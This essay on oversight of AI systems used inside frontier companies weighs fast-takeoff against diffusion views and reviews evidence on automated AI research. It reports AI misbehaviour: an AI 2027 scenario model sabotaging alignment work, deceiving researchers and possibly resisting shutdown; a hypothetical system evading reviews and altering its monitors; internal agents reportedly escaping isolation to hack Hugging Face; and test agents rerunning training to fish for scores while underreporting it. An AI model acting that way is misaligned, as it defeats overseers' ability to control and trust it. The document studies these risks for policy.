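# Oversight of AI development inside companies: what fast-takeoff policy proposals ask for, and why diffusion-focused critics disagree

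## Background: AI systems used inside the companies that build them

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually use a new model internally, often for months, before they sell access to it. Their engineers use it to write code and run experiments, while outsiders know little about what it can do or how staff are using it. Some forecasters and policy researchers want oversight to begin during this period because they hold the fast-takeoff view, which expects AI to take over much of AI research and improve very quickly before the public sees the result. Others hold the diffusion view, which expects AI to change the world through gradual adoption by businesses, hospitals and governments, and they see less reason to supervise development inside the companies.

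*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The definition covers even small in-house tools, but the paper focuses on the most advanced general-purpose systems, which come from a handful of frontier developers. Companies can use these systems internally before releasing them, and may never release some of them. An internal model may run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the version customers later buy, and the company can use it for its most valuable work, building the next model. Stix and colleagues, who wrote for the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, think it plausible that internal models receive light scrutiny, but concede that no public evidence confirms or contradicts this. Even when outside evaluators get access, groups such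 as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, have to justify in advance each piece of information they would like to publish, according to *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the engineering and research that produces better AI systems. Partial automation was already under way in 2024, when Google was using AI to write more than a quarter of its new code. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of such help with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company with AI assistance makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would make in a week and a half without it. The multiplier excludes progress from more computing power. If algorithms and computing power each account for about half of normal progress, as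 *AI 2027* assumes, and AI speeds up only the algorithmic half by a factor *m*, overall progress speeds up by a factor of roughly (*m* + 1)/2. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 5.5.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI. These forecasters do not claim that progress would be limitless, though the term suggests it. In their example, research runs 100 times faster, so five to ten years of ordinary research takes about 18 to 37 days. Research then reaches the same diminishing returns that human researchers would have reached years later.

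The internal–external gap is the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and the best model the public can use. In early 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, guessed in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that three to nine months typically pass between a frontier capability's first appearance and its announcement. He had worked inside one company, and his guess measures time rather than the gap in capability, which also depends on the pace of research. A six-month delay hides six months of progress at the ordinary pace, but it would hide five years of algorithmic progress if research moved ten times as fast.

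### The *AI 2027* scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. Through 2026 OpenBrain behaves much as real companies did, both selling its model Agent-1 and using it to speed up its own research. In January 2027, a new model, Agent-2, triples the pace of algorithmic progress. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and evade detection. OpenBrain gives this danger as its reason for not releasing the model, which it also wants to use for research.

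According to the notes to *AI 2027*, the people who know what Agent-2 can do are 200 employees, 50 government officials and Chinese spies. Of the employees, 140 work on making models more capable and ten on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Five of the officials are from the US AI Safety Institute. In February of the scenario, China steals the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, so the company's secrecy shuts out Congress and the public but not China.

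In the scenario, ordinary oversight arrangements fail once OpenBrain stops releasing its best models. Britain's AI institute has an agreement to see the company's models before deployment, but it covers only external deployment, so the institute learns nothing about Agent-2 or its successor, Agent-3. When OpenBrain introduces new security clearances, it pushes out some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears they might talk. Outside evaluators receive a new model, Agent-3-mini, a week before its public release in July, but it is cheaper and weaker than the Agent-3 that OpenBrain runs internally.

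In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September, and 300,000 copies of it make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-3, which tests its successor, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, as one would expect if the model had been quietly sabotaging that work. Probes of the model's internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover. Each sign might have an innocent explanation. The alignment researchers write an internal memo asking the company to shelve Agent-4, but the leadership hesitates because the Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

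In *AI 2027*, a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times* in October, and the public learns of Agent-4 for the first time. Congress issues subpoenas. Allied governments learn that they have been looking at obsolete models. The White House, which knew about the project but kept misjudging its speed, expands its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee must then decide whether the company should keep using Agent-4 internally, and the story branches on the result of its six-to-four vote.

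In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue. OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and humanity does not survive. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, five times the expertise OpenBrain had before. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, catch them in contradictory lies, shut the model down, and build successors whose reasoning people can read. Humans stay in control, though in practice this means a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. The AI Futures Project has since doubted that this would go so smoothly. Its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* calls it plausible that a model like Agent-4 would resist the shutdown.

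*AI 2027* describes itself as an attempt at predictive accuracy, not a recommendation, though both critics and admirers sometimes read it as a policy programme. It prefers the slowdown decision to the race decision but does not endorse many of the choices in either branch. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal-affairs outlet, that each step was the team's best guess at what would most likely happen next. The team did not set out what it thinks should happen until 2026, in *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, that plan has the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions.

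"AI 2027" does not predict 2027 with confidence. That was the most likely single year, but the median dates for an AI that could replace the best human programmers ranged from 2028 to 2030, and events could plausibly unfold five times faster or slower than described. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it is still a careful guess and therefore weak evidence that secrecy will lead to disaster. It is useful for policy because it identifies particular points at which someone outside the company could have learned something earlier but, in the scenario, did not.

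### Where the proposed measures come from

The proposals predate the scenario. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. Kokotajlo and Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, disagreed about the bill before and after the veto, but agreed that the public and even many experts had no idea what the companies were building and so could not sensibly decide whether to regulate it. In October their TIME article *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposed four remedies, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment.

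The first proposal is for companies to disclose capabilities that are still in development. When a company first observes a major new capability in one of its models, it would tell the public, without explaining how it achieved it. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. The second proposal is for companies to publish the document that sets out how a model is supposed to behave, as Anthropic had done with its "constitution" and OpenAI with its "model spec". Users could then tell a fault from an intended behaviour, and citizens would know what principles companies were training powerful systems to follow.

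Companies would also publish safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model will pursue its intended goals, or at least that it will not cause a catastrophe. Companies could redact trade secrets from these documents. Finally, the law would protect employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks, with the last version of SB 1047 as the starting point for drafting.

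This list is deliberately modest. Ball and Kokotajlo chose transparency because they thought it had a lower downside than other regulation and a better chance of wide support. Their approach leaves much to the company's discretion. The company's own safety plan determines which capabilities count as major, and no regulator could reject its safety case. Ball and Kokotajlo were counting on outside scientists to read the published documents and object.

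Government also has a small role in the 2024 list, where it does little more than pass on information. Stix and colleagues give it a larger one. They propose that before a company begins using a system internally, it write a document describing the system's capabilities, test results and safety measures, and share it with selected staff and relevant government agencies. With that addition, the four measures in dispute are disclosure about internal models, safety cases, whistleblower protection, and government insight into automated research.

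Kokotajlo argued more bluntly against secret training in a post he published on 18 April 2025, after keeping it in draft for a year. The post is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects a company that builds AGI to hide it for some months while using it to automate research, because its leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down. He predicts that they would tell the White House, because a president who shares the secret will regard a whistleblower as a traitor. A few dozen people would then judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group would decide which of their worries to take seriously.

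He once opposed such openness because he thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, and that the best protection against misuse of AGI was for well-meaning people to build it first. By 2025 he thought rivals would race as hard as they could regardless, and that even well-meaning people would be tempted to abuse so much power. He compares secret AI development to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. The comparison works better for foreign governments with spies than for competing companies, which might learn something useful if a rival disclosed its unreleased results.

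In the AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo endorses the 2024 demands and goes well beyond them. Once a company's models reached a set score on agreed tests, the company would post its best internal results on a public leaderboard. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. It would also keep a public safety case up to date and let employees criticise it online without prior approval. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, and he is less sure of these recommendations than of the diagnosis behind them.

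Support for transparency has never been limited to one side of the AI policy debate. Ball, who had opposed Kokotajlo over SB 1047, later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a note in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes both men, along with the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, as part of a growing coalition for more openness.

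### The diffusion view

The leading statement of the diffusion-focused position is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They argue that after someone invents a better AI method, people must still build products on it and reorganise their work around them, which takes decades however fast the methods improve. They reject fast-takeoff scenarios, and they prefer resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, to drastic measures that presuppose an uncontrollable superintelligence. Reducing uncertainty is also among their main policy goals. Their sharpest disagreement with the fast-takeoff camp is about deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits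 and risks arise mainly when AI is deployed, and much less during development. The fast-takeoff camp sees the main danger in deployment inside the company, where using the current model and developing the next one are the same activity.

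## The argument for oversight before release

The case for supervising AI systems while only their developers are using them rests on five premises:

1. Companies use their most capable systems internally before they release them.
2. Automated AI research could widen the internal–external gap.
3. An unreleased system can still cause serious harm: its developers may lose control of it, someone may steal it, or it may give one company too much power.
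4. Testing before release and feedback from the market do not catch these harms.
5. If governments start building oversight only after research has begun to accelerate, it will come too late.

Only the claims about the widening gap and about timing depend on the fast-takeoff view. Someone who expects gradual change could accept the rest and conclude that internal use needs some supervision, though less urgently.

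### Companies use their best systems first

OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and kept Voice Engine, which generates speech, in-house for more than a year. Stix and colleagues collected these cases, along with an Anthropic employee's statement that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched that November. They concede that the public evidence is limited but expect internal-only use to grow for two commercial reasons. AI researchers are a frontier company's scarcest labour, so a system that can do their work may be worth more to the company if used internally than if sold. Selling access to its best system also gives competitors access to it.

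Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen thought that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. In November 2026, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* reports that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether.

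Competition, however, pushes companies to release models sooner. Buck Shlegeris, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, guesses that a job at a frontier company would tell him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. His figure covers everything a safety researcher might want to know, including how trustworthy the managers are, so it is only a rough guide to the capability gap between internal and public models. He doubts that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months. But he expects delays to grow again if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it clearly ahead, because that company would feel less pressure to release. Mills's sources say releases have also been delayed because the companies have struggled to make their strongest models safe enough to sell, a problem that competition does not remove.

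A company that released every model immediately would still use its models in ways that outsiders could not see. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines internal deployment as a developer's use of any model for privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models, whether or not customers can buy the model too. It rejects the usual definition, which covers only systems that nobody outside the company can use. Under the broader definition, the first premise holds even when the delay before release is short, but it becomes a claim about hidden uses of a model that may itself be public.

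### How internal use differs from public use

Customers use a model through a metered and logged interface, and the developer has trained their version to refuse dangerous requests. Employees may have a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request, because it is more useful to researchers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes other ways in which internal use can be much less restricted. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a model's behaviour, and can connect the model to other tools and AI systems. An internal system may read the company's private code, write its own code and launch training runs.

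Internal tasks also matter more. A fault in a system that helps build the next model can carry over into that model, which is more serious than a bad answer to a customer. Kwon and Casper call internal use "upstream" of public products because it determines which products will exist, and when. The user of an internal system may also be another AI system, so sometimes no person is watching.

### How far ahead a hidden model could be

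Faster research would widen the gap between a company's internal and public models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company keeps each new model to itself for six months. At the ordinary pace of research, the internal model is six months ahead of the public one. If research runs four times faster, it is two years of ordinary progress ahead. Reports to a regulator would also go out of date faster, with each quarterly report a year of ordinary progress behind by the time the next one arrived.

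| Overall pace of research (invented) | Lead of the internal model after a six-month delay | How far a quarterly report lags when the next one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 months of ordinary progress | 3 months of ordinary progress |
| Twice as fast | 1 year | 6 months |
| Four times as fast | 2 years | 1 year |

Faster releases would narrow the gap, but to keep it from growing, companies would have to shorten the delay before release as quickly as research sped up. At four times the ordinary pace, a company would have to release its models after six weeks to keep its lead at six months of ordinary progress.

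The fourfold figure is well above Anthropic's estimate for its Mythos model, cited in METR (2026), of an overall speed-up "well short of" a factor of two. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that labour would have to become about five times faster to double overall progress, and Anthropic's estimate is far higher. Under the simple formula in *AI 2027*, a fourfold overall speed-up would require algorithmic progress to run seven times faster.

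*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that research might still accelerate that much. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether the feedback loop outruns the growing difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β*, where *λ* measures how strongly extra research labour speeds up progress and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

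Historical data on three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the underlying figures to get *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality makes progress about 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months.

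Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation leaves out a good deal. The uncertainty ranges for *r* extend below 1 in two of the three areas. The data come from years when computing power grew rapidly, which probably makes *r* look higher than it would with a fixed stock of chips. If experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data imply that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. Shortages of training data, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and training runs that last three months or more could also slow research.

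These objections count heavily against a tenfold acceleration, but the second premise requires a much smaller one. A company that doubled its pace would double its lead for any given delay, and each quarterly report would be six months of ordinary progress out of date by the time the next one came.

### Harm without a release

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had argued the same in January 2025. It listed the main dangers as theft, misuse by employees, and AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

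Theft is the least speculative danger posed by an unreleased model. Anyone who copies a model's weights can use it without the restrictions that the company places on customers. METR points out that ending internal use does not remove this danger, because the weights still exist. In an interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo called it "quite plausible" that China would steal the weights of a leading American model. However, the obvious remedy is better security, and publicity could increase the risk by showing thieves what is worth stealing. METR accepts that secrecy gives some protection. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to let outsiders check a company's security, but a weaker reason to announce what its models can do.

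To illustrate loss of control, Stix and colleagues imagine a company that instructs an internal system to improve AI research. The system cuts training costs to a third, so its developers give it more resources and autonomy. Ethics reviews and legal checks then slow it down, and it finds ways around them. Because each evasion helps it complete its task, training reinforces evasion, along with gathering resources and hiding its actions. Eventually the system could alter the software that monitors it or sabotage safety research that might expose it.

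This scenario is hypothetical, and when Stix and colleagues wrote it, the only evidence they could cite was clumsy deception by models in controlled tests. Part of it has since become less speculative. Chan and colleagues recount how, in July 2026, internal OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation coordinated with one another, gained access to the internet and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The incident shows that unreleased systems can harm outsiders, but not that a system can build up power over months, which is the harder part of the scenario to believe.

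A system that works as its developers intend could still concentrate power. In another scenario from Stix and colleagues, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model and begin using it for their own ends. Coups have traditionally needed many people, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plot, but an AI workforce would remove that obstacle. Outsiders might notice nothing, because a company that advances through better software does not need to build conspicuous new data centres.

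Close competition makes such dominance less likely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. Chan and colleagues also accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments, supply chains and regulatory approvals take time. But a four-month lag is reassuring only while everyone's research moves at a similar pace. If the leader alone accelerated, its rivals could fall years behind before they or their governments noticed. Concentrated power is therefore the harm in the third premise that depends most on a fast takeoff, while theft depends on it least.

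### What testing before release misses

When METR made its argument, many company safety policies and much of the work of outside evaluators, including METR, centred on testing models before public release. That approach suits products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars, which carmakers crash-test before selling. But a powerful AI system can endanger the public before it is released. By the time evaluators test it for release, an employee may already have misused it, a spy may have copied it, or the system may have sabotaged research.

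Market feedback comes even later, when a company sells a model and users report faults, researchers and competitors examine it, and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper observe that internal use produces none of this feedback, so outsiders depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Public tests of AI capabilities do not fill the gap because, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, they cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. Outside auditors do not fill it either. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), their current work largely excludes the risks of internal use before release.

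Outsiders find problems that a company's employees have missed. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Companies also have less commercial reason to fix faults that no customer will see. A company could reply that its employees are the best testers because they are experts, use the system all day, and would be among the first to suffer if it sabotaged their work. Some companies also publish results voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, released its evaluations of Mythos a month after it began using the model internally. Anthropic also gave Rein his access, so his findings show the value of outside scrutiny but don't settle whether the law should require it.

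METR considers testing before release necessary but insufficient. It also asks companies to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to test for dangerous capabilities before many employees start using it. It wants companies to secure the model's weights, monitor internal use, and publish their policies for deciding whether to build a more powerful model.

Governments already oversee other dangerous products before anyone sells them. Stix and colleagues reviewed American law and found that a laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it may possess Ebola virus, and must submit plans for security, biosafety and accidents. A manufacturer that wants to test a new pesticide needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency, which considers earlier toxicity results before granting one. To test-market a new chemical, a company must persuade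 the agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity it will make and how many people it will expose.

So it would not be unusual for a government to supervise a product before its sale, but that does not settle whether it should license AI development. Regulators know that Ebola kills, and toxicologists can measure how much of a pesticide harms a fish, but nobody has an equally reliable way to measure how likely an AI system is to deceive its developers. The chemical rule for the activity most like ordinary AI research is also the lightest one. A company that makes small quantities of a new substance solely for research need not notify the agency, but it must assess the health risks and warn everyone who may come into contact with the substance, including its employees. The equivalent for AI would be a written risk assessment that the company shares with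 the staff who use the system.

### Why oversight would have to come first

California enacted its next frontier AI bill, SB 53, a year after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Kwon and Casper say SB 53 still leaves key terms about internal use undefined. By the figures Chan and colleagues use, fully automated research would be about three times faster at the end of such a year than at its start. They conclude that governments must prepare in advance, because legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish. The public may also have less information when it matters most. Shlegeris expects the leading company to delay releases and its employees to gossip less during an intelligence explosion, so the public might have its say only after the important decisions had become irreversible.

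The case for waiting is that nobody can write good rules for something that has not happened. Officials do not know which measurements would reveal an acceleration, and Chan and colleagues admit that it is hard to define an intelligence explosion. If a law required the wrong measurements, companies would spend effort reporting numbers of little use to regulators. Disclosure could also do harm. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company revealed that it was shifting its computing power to internal research, its competitors might feel compelled to do the same. A government could also use emergency powers to favour one company by slowing all the others.

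Chan and colleagues answer that governments should start collecting information and drawing up emergency plans now, and activate stronger measures only as evidence emerges. Anthropic takes a similar position on the most drastic step, slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. According to The Decoder, it wants the world to have that option. This approach suits reporting, which imposes a fairly small burden if no takeoff comes and would help show whether one is coming. It is less suited to permits and limits on research, because once a government has such powers it may use them on weak evidence.

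## How far AI research has been automated, and whether progress is speeding up

Governments that wait for evidence before adopting stronger measures need to know what evidence to look for. Discussions of automated AI research often merge three claims: that AI does much of the work, that it could do all of it, and that automation makes AI capabilities grow faster. A company can hand most of its coding to AI while people still choose every project. It could also automate all of its research without speeding up progress, if it was short of computing power or good ideas had become harder to find. By December 2026 there was strong evidence that AI did much of the work, fairly good evidence that publicly available models could not do all of it, and only early signs of faster progress.

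### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), released in September. It reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day of human labour. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. The ratio works out to about 25 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running round the clock for each researcher. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than researchers worked.

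Running time measures the agents' effort but is easily mistaken for a measure of their results. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, says the agents produce more than three days of research output for each human day, which OpenAI did not claim. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets the ratio more carefully, as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents and not the number of researchers they could replace. Use also varies widely among researchers. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day, while those in the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

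OpenAI also announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a list of more than sixty research tasks from Epoch AI. Output in every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those the agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. These figures are approximate, because an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes.

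OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a second report in November, examined where agents remain unreliable. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

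Anthropic makes a stronger claim but has published less data to support it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made fewer than 10% of the decisions about direction. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account, in which people set the direction. But the two companies may be counting different things, since a project involves many small choices of direction and only a few decisions about whether to pursue it.

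METR's "time horizon" is the most widely cited measure from outside the companies. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) puts the best model's horizon at 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. More recently, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

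A company cannot assume that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do a day and a half of work alone. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Extrapolating from the chart gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate of about 9 minutes. When he compared the same models, the forecasts were still 33 and 41 times too high.

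Those few minutes are consistent with OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of several hours. An agent that completes half of its long tasks saves a researcher a lot of time if the researcher can tell which tasks succeeded. But it cannot run a project unattended, because one undetected failure can ruin all the later work that depends on it. Naam's ratios depend on converting scores from a general capability index into task lengths, and some of the tasks people gave the agents may have been impossible. His comparison is therefore better evidence that there is a large gap between benchmarks and daily work than of the gap's exact size.

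### Whether AI could do all of it

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, divides AI research into software engineering and "research taste", the ability to decide which experiments are worth running. It finds good evidence that AI is rapidly improving at engineering, but less clear evidence for taste. In Anthropic's tests, its models now clearly outperform people at making AI training run faster, given the same amount of time. Over eight months, the models also became much better at loosely specified problems from the work of Anthropic's technical staff.

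The most striking comparison IFP cites comes from an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement, while two human researchers achieved 23% in a similar amount of time (five to seven days). The models had to propose and test their own hypotheses, so the task required more than coding. But this appears to be the same experiment that *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) classifies as a test with an automatic score. The agents did not have to decide what would count as an answer, and they could keep trying whatever raised the score.

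Kirgis and colleagues designed a "shadow evaluation" to remove that help. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that a table of data differs from the data a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days on each question, with $3,000 of model use, access to the web and computing power for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

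Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing almost every technical fault themselves. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' judgement was much worse. They began with ideas like those of the human authors, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and gave them up too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers rejected their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

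Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders, who had already chosen their own approaches to the questions, knew that an AI had written the submissions. The result also supports the diffusion view of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are members of the research team. The team reduced the risk of bias by releasing the reviews and by repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, where nearly all the same failures occurred. Lack of time was not the agents' main problem, even though they had six days and the human authors had spent months on their questions, because the agents stopped with so much of their budget left.

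Epoch AI avoided subjective grading by comparing AI agents with a known human invention. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), its researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for post-training, the later stage of training that refines a model's abilities. The human method, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, was published too recently for either agent to have seen it. Each agent had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used for AI, and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a more generous reading, but its method made training much slower, and its improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

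Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to test well. It mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol did not mention them in its own. Someone therefore had to check everything the agents submitted, which reduces the time automation saves. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in training came closer but still fell short, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

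Both studies judged agents against successful human research. Most researchers' attempts to invent a training method also fail, so an agent could fall short of that standard and still be as good as an average employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that on more ordinary work, the best models averaged 65% against the standards Epoch AI sets for its own staff. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the models had to gather context and use tools as employees do.

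Companies may nevertheless be able to train their models to have research taste. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found. If such reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, a company could reward its models for work that the reviewers approve, much as it rewards them for code that passes tests. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it, because both papers were poor and the AI reviewers might have rejected any paper.

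### Why faster work may not mean faster progress

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows why a research project may not go much faster even if AI does most of its tasks well. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the project's time by a factor *s*, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall speedup to 1/(1 − *p*), however fast the AI becomes.

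| Share of project time that AI speeds up (invented) | Overall speed-up if AI does that part ten times faster | Overall speed-up if AI does that part instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The formula in *AI 2027* takes the speed-up in algorithmic progress as given, while Amdahl's law limits how large that speed-up can become. This is why a forecaster can expect nearly complete automation but only modest acceleration. If the last few per cent of the work is waiting for experiments or choosing between them, those tasks will take up most of the time once everything else is fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks in this way.

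Computing power is the bottleneck that more AI labour can do least to relieve. Agents can design many experiments, but each one needs chips, and the agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially since 2025, so the record does not show how much the agents contributed. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that better judgement about which experiments to run would make each one more useful, and that agents can get more work out of existing chips. Anthropic's results on speeding up training give that reply some support.

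The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that this kind of friction will prevent a takeoff, even though AI has become central to building AI. An intelligence explosion requires models to keep improving their successors, with each improvement larger than the last and no efficiency lost. He expects efficiency losses throughout. Agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and much of the difficulty is in gaining the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else.

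Lambert also doubts that a company can use very large numbers of agents well. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four, but few people could keep 30 or 40 usefully busy, and hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of one model also tend to propose similar solutions. In Chan and colleagues' terms, he is arguing that *λ*, the return on extra research labour, will be lower for AI than it was for people. The historical figures cannot rule this out, because they come from human researchers, who differ from one another more than copies of a model do.

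Lambert's argument is weaker against agents that manage other agents. OpenAI's researchers already use agents that start subordinate agents, so a person need not think of every task. Lambert expects the managing models to run into the same limit, but he offers no measurement of where it lies. He also thinks people will keep control of research budgets worth billions of dollars, but that is up to companies, and competition could lead them to give up that control. Even so, he expects rapid progress for a year or more and "socially destabilizing changes" within a few years. He disagrees with the fast-takeoff camp much more about whether improvement will keep accelerating than about whether it will matter.

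### Whether capabilities are growing faster

If automation were already speeding up progress substantially, new models should be arriving ahead of the established trend. After testing its Mythos models, Anthropic said they had set a new, steeper trend. IFP contrasts this with Epoch AI's independent measurements, which showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

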